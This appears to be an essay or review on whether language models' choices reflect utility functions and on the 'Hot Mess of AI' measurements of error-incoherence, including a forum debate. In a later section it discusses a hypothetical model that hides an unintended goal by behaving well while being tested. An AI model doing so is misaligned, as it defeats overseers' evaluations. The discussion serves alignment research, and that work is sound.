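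A defender of utility functions might explain these findings in two ways. The first is that the models may not believe the sponsor exists. Under the standard rule, the benefit of working harder is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize. A model that doesn't believe in the sponsor expects no increase, so it has no reason to work harder, however valuable the prize. Its utilities could then be real but have no effect because of its beliefs. But the same disbelief should have stopped the harmful causes from mattering, unless training has taught models to react to harmful requests regardless of the consequences they expect. The second explanation is that many of the less preferred outcomes also involved saving lives. A person might rank one country above another and still write an equally good essay to save lives in either. Zhou and Ackerman's finding that preferred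 outcomes didn't improve the work even compared with no outcome at all weakens this explanation.

### A utility function that includes the context

The strongest reply to all these results is that the utility function has another input, the context. *U*(*o*), which scores outcome *o*, becomes *U*(*o*, *c*), which scores outcome *o* in context *c*. A model that values money less in a Reddit post is then no more inconsistent than a person who wants an umbrella only when it rains. In the writing experiment, the function could give the same score to all harmless causes whenever the model is competing for a sponsor.

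This reply is right that preferences can change with context without being irrational. But without further restrictions, the new function is just a table. For 50 outcomes and five contexts, it needs 250 average utilities. It can fit every shift that Trhlik and colleagues measured, and would have fitted the opposite shifts equally well. It also makes no predictions for a sixth context, such as a legal memo, until somebody has collected the model's choices there.

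To predict anything, the function needs a rule that connects contexts. In the $1 million example, the rule might be that informal writing lowers the utility of money by 0.9. A script for a video blog is also informal, so the rule predicts that there, too, preventing a death will count for five times as much as the money. If it counts for only twice as much, the rule is wrong.

The data already count against a rule based only on formality. An outcome's rank moved by an average of 2.9 places between the Reddit post and the video script, which are both informal, but only 1.9 places between the video script and the school essay. A better rule would need to use some other feature of the task, and whoever proposes it should name that feature before looking at the new context.

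There are signs that such rules exist. In the country experiment, all five models moved towards countries of the Global South when writing a video script, and towards those of the Global North in the neutral condition, relative to their own averages. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in shopping decisions. Every model chose a premium option more often when the prompt gave a pleasure-related reason, such as buying a special treat, than when it gave a practical one, and the average model was more than twice as likely to do so. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the cue, so knowing its direction would not have been enough to predict its size well. Presenting the purchase as a treat raised premium choices by 248 per cent relative to a normal purchase, whereas paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised them by only 36 per cent.

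Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They used three games in which a player can gain at the expense of a partner or the environment. Players pay into a common fund in one game, pay to avoid a shared loss in another, and draw on a resource that can run out in the third. The researchers used the same utility function for all three, with weights for the player's own money, the partner's money, inequality and the environment.

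Utilities fitted to standard questionnaire-style choices did poorly. On those questions, three models gave the partner's money about as much weight as their own, but in the games they gave it almost none. The gap remained in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't fully explain it.

Utilities fitted to one game did much better at predicting play in the others. Abels and colleagues told the models what to care about, such as only the environment. They then fitted a function to a model's play in one game and used it unchanged to predict the model's moves in another. Its predictions were usually at least as accurate as those for a perfect player who followed the instructions, even though the function had no access to the instructions.

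A utility function has to do this to be more than a record, but Abels and colleagues did not transfer the function alone. They also transferred five numbers describing how the model makes decisions, including how far ahead it plans, how much it discounts later rounds and how often it repeats its last move. When they assumed nearly perfect planning and fitted only the preferences, the predictions within each game got worse. The games also had much in common, since the prompt always disclosed the rule the partner followed and the outcomes always involved the same quantities. Even so, when the three models were told to care only about the environment, they gave it an average weight of 0.99 in the game about avoiding a loss and 0.42 in the game about a shared resource.

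A context-dependent function would also have to predict what happens when somebody tries to change it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with medical diagnoses. The researchers asked a model how likely a patient was to have a disease, and separately asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. From the two sets of answers, they worked out how bad each kind of error would have to be to explain the model's choices.

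For example, suppose a missed disease is five times as bad as a false alarm and the model can't defer. It should then diagnose the disease whenever the probability is above one in six, the point at which the two errors have equal expected losses. If a model puts the probability at 30 per cent and still rules the disease out, its choice implies that it weighs the errors differently. Yamin and colleagues found that the weights inferred from a model's choices helped to predict how much an intervention on its objective would improve its decisions. But all the models had difficulty using different weights when told to, and they described their own weights poorly. Someone who knows roughly which utility function fits a model's choices therefore may not be able to change it by instructing the model.

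The context might also affect a model's choices through habits kept from its starting model, rather than through utility. Under the formula for fine-tuning with a penalty, some of these habits remain, and they can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose the reward favours outcome A over outcome B by 1 in every context, and *β*, the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model, is also 1. If the starting model is equally likely to choose either outcome in a neutral prompt, the ideal fine-tuned model chooses A 73 per cent of the time. If the starting model chooses A only 20 per cent of the time in Reddit posts, the fine-tuned model chooses it there 40 per cent of the time, so the preference reverses even though the reward is the same. Trhlik and colleagues suspect something like this, since models first learn from text by many different groups of people and later training may leave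 much of that variety in place.

A utility function that takes context as an input could also describe the reversal, but the two accounts predict different results if the developer trains with a smaller penalty. With *β* at 0.25, the model would choose A in 98 per cent of neutral prompts and 93 per cent of Reddit posts, so its choices would be similar in both contexts. If the model's utilities favoured B in Reddit posts, making it better at pursuing them would instead increase the difference between its choices in the two contexts.

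## Whether language models' errors on long tasks follow a single goal

A language model's choices can vary even when its task stays the same. If a model fails at a long task ten times in the same way, it may be pursuing a goal that its developers didn't intend. A wrong goal seems a poor explanation if the model fails differently each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of models' error is consistent and how much varies between attempts, and found that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer. The research came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and it started an argument about whether such a measurement is evidence about a model's goals.

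### Consistent and inconsistent error

Suppose a delivery robot should stop at a line. Over many attempts it stops 0.3 metres too far on average, and its stopping points scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Its bias is 0.3 and its variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The average squared distance from the line is the squared bias plus the variance, which is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

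$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

The robot's value is 0.1, on a scale where 0 means that the agent makes the same mistake on every attempt and 1 means that its mistakes cancel out on average.

For programming tasks, the researchers scored each automated test of the code as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If a model passes a test in a share *p* of its attempts, its error is 1 − *p*, which splits into a squared bias of (1 − *p*)² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). For a single test, error-incoherence is therefore *p*. It is 0 for a test the model always fails and 0.9 for one it fails one time in ten. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers asked the main models to give each answer a probability, and split the error with a formula that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Using squared errors instead gave similar results.

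The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which comes in many sizes. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), 500 programming problems (SWE-bench Verified), and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each model made 30 attempts at each question or problem. For the science and exam questions, they put ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and took three answers with each set.

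### Longer reasoning and larger models

Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning in every model and task, and also with the number of actions in the programming problems. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at one question about being disconnected, but the researchers picked this question because it was among the most variable.

Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with more reasoning.

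This still doesn't prove that longer reasoning makes a model erratic. On some questions, short arguments may support only one answer while long arguments can support several. For example, a short solution to a physics problem might apply the standard formula, while a long one has to choose between approximations that lead to different answers. Long attempts would then disagree more often because of the question, regardless of who was answering it. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So a model's answers tend to be less consistent when its reasoning happens to run long, but allowing it to reason for longer doesn't seem to cause the inconsistency.

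On easy exam questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions they had higher error-incoherence, because variance fell more slowly than bias as the models grew. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also tended to rise with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. Larger models were more accurate throughout, so these results concern the kind of mistakes they still made.

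In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that networks learn the right target before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Based on these results, they suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They also divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the designers wanted. Better training can shrink only the first, so they recommend relatively more research on badly chosen rewards.

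### What the ratio hides

Now suppose an engineer recalibrates the delivery robot so that it stops only 0.01 metres too far on average, with a variance of 0.0099. Its squared bias is 0.0001, so its total error is 0.01, a tenth of what it was. The standard deviation of its stopping points is 0.0995 metres, almost the same as before. Its error-incoherence has risen from 0.1 to 0.99, even though the robot is no more erratic and serves the engineer's goal much better.

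*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar example and questions why such a model should reassure anyone, since a model with a tiny error and a high ratio could still pursue goals that conflict with ours. The reply also notes that a rock, or a broken program that always gives the same answer, counts as perfectly coherent.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, accepted the point about the broken program. He thought the ratio was undefined for a rock until somebody specified what the rock was supposed to achieve. But he maintained that it is much better for a model's errors to be mostly variance, because any unintended goal the model pursues is then unlikely to stay the same across copies or over time.

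Whether that follows depends on which outcome the researcher scores. Suppose the man who loses every game of chess really does want to lose. In a position with one good move and ten bad ones, he picks a bad move at random. If the researcher compares his moves with the good one, using squared errors, the squared bias is 1.1 and the variance is 0.9, so his error-incoherence is 0.45. If she scores only the results of his games, his error-incoherence is 0, because he always loses. An agent's mistakes can therefore vary while serving a single goal, if there are many ways to achieve it.

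A low ratio isn't evidence of a wrong goal either, because inability and a wrong goal both appear as bias. A model that fails to carry the one in every long addition makes a consistent mistake, but it isn't aiming for the wrong total. The LessWrong reply raises this objection to the experiment with small networks, where the smallest ones had a high bias because they couldn't follow the procedure.

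Another commenter considered the main result trivial, since harder tasks bring more mistakes and there is no reason to expect more *consistent* wrongdoing. But greater difficulty doesn't guarantee the result. Suppose a model taking three programming tests on a short task always passes two and never passes the third. All its error is bias. If it always passes one and never passes the other two on a longer task, all its error is still bias. If it instead passes each test half the time, the ratio of variance to total error rises to 0.5. The result therefore requires models on longer tasks to pass the same test on some attempts and fail it on others, which Hägele and colleagues found that they do.

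The dispute about model size is harder to settle in the paper's favour. The LessWrong reply notes that error-incoherence fell on four of five groups of questions as Gemma models grew. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of three kinds of evidence show a clear rise in incoherence with intelligence. But those two are the experiment with small networks and a survey of people's opinions, while the measurements on language models themselves are mixed.

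Some of the criticism concerned Anthropic's blog post rather than the paper. The researchers originally wrote in the post that variance "dominates on complex tasks". After the criticism, they limited this claim to long tasks and described their results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures. They also warned that they can measure bias and variance only where there is a well-defined right answer, so they can learn little from this method about hidden or open-ended goals. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the post and said they had put it together much more hastily than the paper. A colleague suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. The conference version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

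The two sides also disagree about a model that hides its goal. Sohl-Dickstein thinks such a model would show up as bias, because it consistently achieves something other than what its developers want. The LessWrong critic had earlier suggested that such a model might look incoherent but friendly while anyone was measuring it. For instance, it might behave well throughout the test and make only a few unintended errors. The critic's point seems right, though it applies to most tests of behaviour.

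### Do smarter agents behave less coherently?

The paper grew out of a survey that Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023 as *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He had noticed that people who fear a superintelligent AI pursuing the wrong goal usually assume it will pursue one goal very consistently. But humans are the most intelligent animals, and they often undermine their own plans.

For his essay "The hot mess theory of AI misalignment", Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked four acquaintances to list 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five other people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew his hypothesis. Those judging coherence were asked how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity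 is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Among living creatures, among organisations and among machine learning models, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

The judges agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein warned that they may have understood the question differently. He also suggested that a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand less of its behaviour.

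Readers added that a judge can mistake simple behaviour for the pursuit of a goal because it is easy to summarise. One of them imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. A thirsty rat might learn to pull the lever, finding a new way to get what it needs. The tree won't, even though its behaviour is easier to describe. The list of organisations may also have produced part of the pattern. If institutions become well known by being either clever or well coordinated, a list of well-known institutions leaves out most that are neither, so cleverness will seem to go with poor coordination.

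Another objection is that the pattern, even if real, is not reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein himself noted that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90 per cent of it coherently has an effectiveness of 9, while one with a capability of 1,000 that applies only 30 per cent has an effectiveness of 300. People can likewise kill microbes with bleach without being more single-minded than the microbes.

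Developers also select for this product rather than for raw intelligence. They train models to finish long jobs, and customers stop paying for agents that drift off task. This pressure is more direct than the one in coherence arguments, which rely on an inconsistent agent wasting resources. Sohl-Dickstein answers that laboratories work to reduce total error and put no particular pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. Both claims can be true, because selecting agents that finish long jobs should make them fail less often at what their developers train them to do, but it doesn't determine what kinds of failure remain.

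### Evidence from other studies

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for the newer models. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

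One of their measures is how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task under identical conditions. If it succeeds in a share *p* of attempts, its score is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. When a model improves from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its score drops from 1 to 0, and it climbs back only to 0.64 when the model succeeds nine times in ten. Some inconsistency may just be a stage between being unable to do a task and doing it reliably.

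*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) reports that a GPT-5 model's success rate on simulated physical tasks of four increasing lengths fell from 93 per cent to 41, 26 and 7 per cent. The standard deviation across three runs was 6 percentage points at the shortest and longest lengths, and 17 and 23 at the two in between. Three runs give only rough figures, but the model's success rate varied least where it nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, and its consistent failure on the longest tasks is not evidence that it wanted to fail.

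Attempts can also disagree with one another even when each is internally consistent. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that most failures begin with an early mistake, after which the model reasons plausibly and at length from the mistaken premise. If ten attempts start from ten different mistakes, their errors will be highly incoherent by the measure of Hägele and colleagues, but an observer of any single attempt would see an agent acting consistently on its premise.

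Agents are also sometimes inconsistent within a single attempt. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) looked at agents that had to choose between waiting and eating, and counted explanations that argued for both. Among agents that failed, 0.43 per cent of those with the least dense reasoning contradicted themselves in this way, compared with 1.89 per cent of those with the densest. Almost none of the agents contradicted themselves, and the correlation was only 0.04, so dense reasoning is a very weak sign of contradiction.

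METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that agents can pursue a goal persistently. It found that hundreds of AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had worked towards a common objective over several days. Error-incoherence can't rule out such cases because it is an average over many failures, and a model that is inconsistent in most of them can still pursue a goal persistently in the few that matter most.

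### Random variation and dependence on context

Inconsistent answers support the view that a model's behaviour follows from its whole set of constraints, rather than from a utility function, only if the answers vary in an orderly way with something in the model's situation. When a model answers the same prompt differently on two occasions, its training, instructions and task haven't changed, so they can't explain the difference. They may still determine how likely each answer is, as a budget did for the choices of the households that chose at random.

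Error-incoherence can mix variation caused by changes in the prompt with random variation. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a researcher asks it with ten different sets of examples in the prompt. One model is always right with five of the sets and always wrong with the other five. Another model picks an answer at random every time. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, both models have an average score of 0.5, a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, so both have an error-incoherence of 0.5. But someone who knows which examples are in the prompt can predict every answer the first model gives, and can do no better than chance with the second.

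Repeating each prompt many times separates them, because

$$\text{total variance}=\text{average variance within a prompt}+\text{variance between the prompts' averages}$$

These terms are 0 and 0.25 for the model that depends on the examples, and 0.25 and 0 for the random model. Hägele and colleagues counted how often models changed their answers to science questions when resampled with the same examples and when given different ones. Their main results for these questions, however, combine the two sources of inconsistency. They repeated the programming problems without changing the examples, so the inconsistency there is closer to purely random variation.

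Other researchers measure random variation separately from the effects of changing the prompt. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) asks each question ten times in the same words, and then in 30 different wordings with the sampling temperature set to zero, which removes most of the randomness. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency under identical conditions separately from robustness to a reworded instruction or a rearranged database. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that between 10 and 34 per cent of the variance in outputs on creative tasks came from the same model answering the same prompt differently. A researcher who collects one answer per prompt can mistake this noise for an effect of the prompt. The shifts in preference between news articles and Reddit posts are better evidence of dependence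 on context, because they are based on many repeated choices.

An account based on constraints needs a rule that works for new prompts, just as a utility function that takes the context as an input does. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes such rules for agents. An agent may lose track of an important instruction it read thousands of words earlier in a task. It may never look for information it could have obtained by asking one question. Or it may have all the relevant information in view and still choose badly because its values are wrong for that situation. The post suggests repeating failed tasks with the instruction restated just before the decision, and then with an explicit chance to ask for more information. It attributes failures that persist after both changes to the agent's values.

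The post predicts that these two changes would fix the large majority of failures, but it doesn't report testing this. If the prediction is right, many errors that look random in a table of results come from limits on memory and information, and a developer who responded by changing the model's goals would be addressing the wrong cause.
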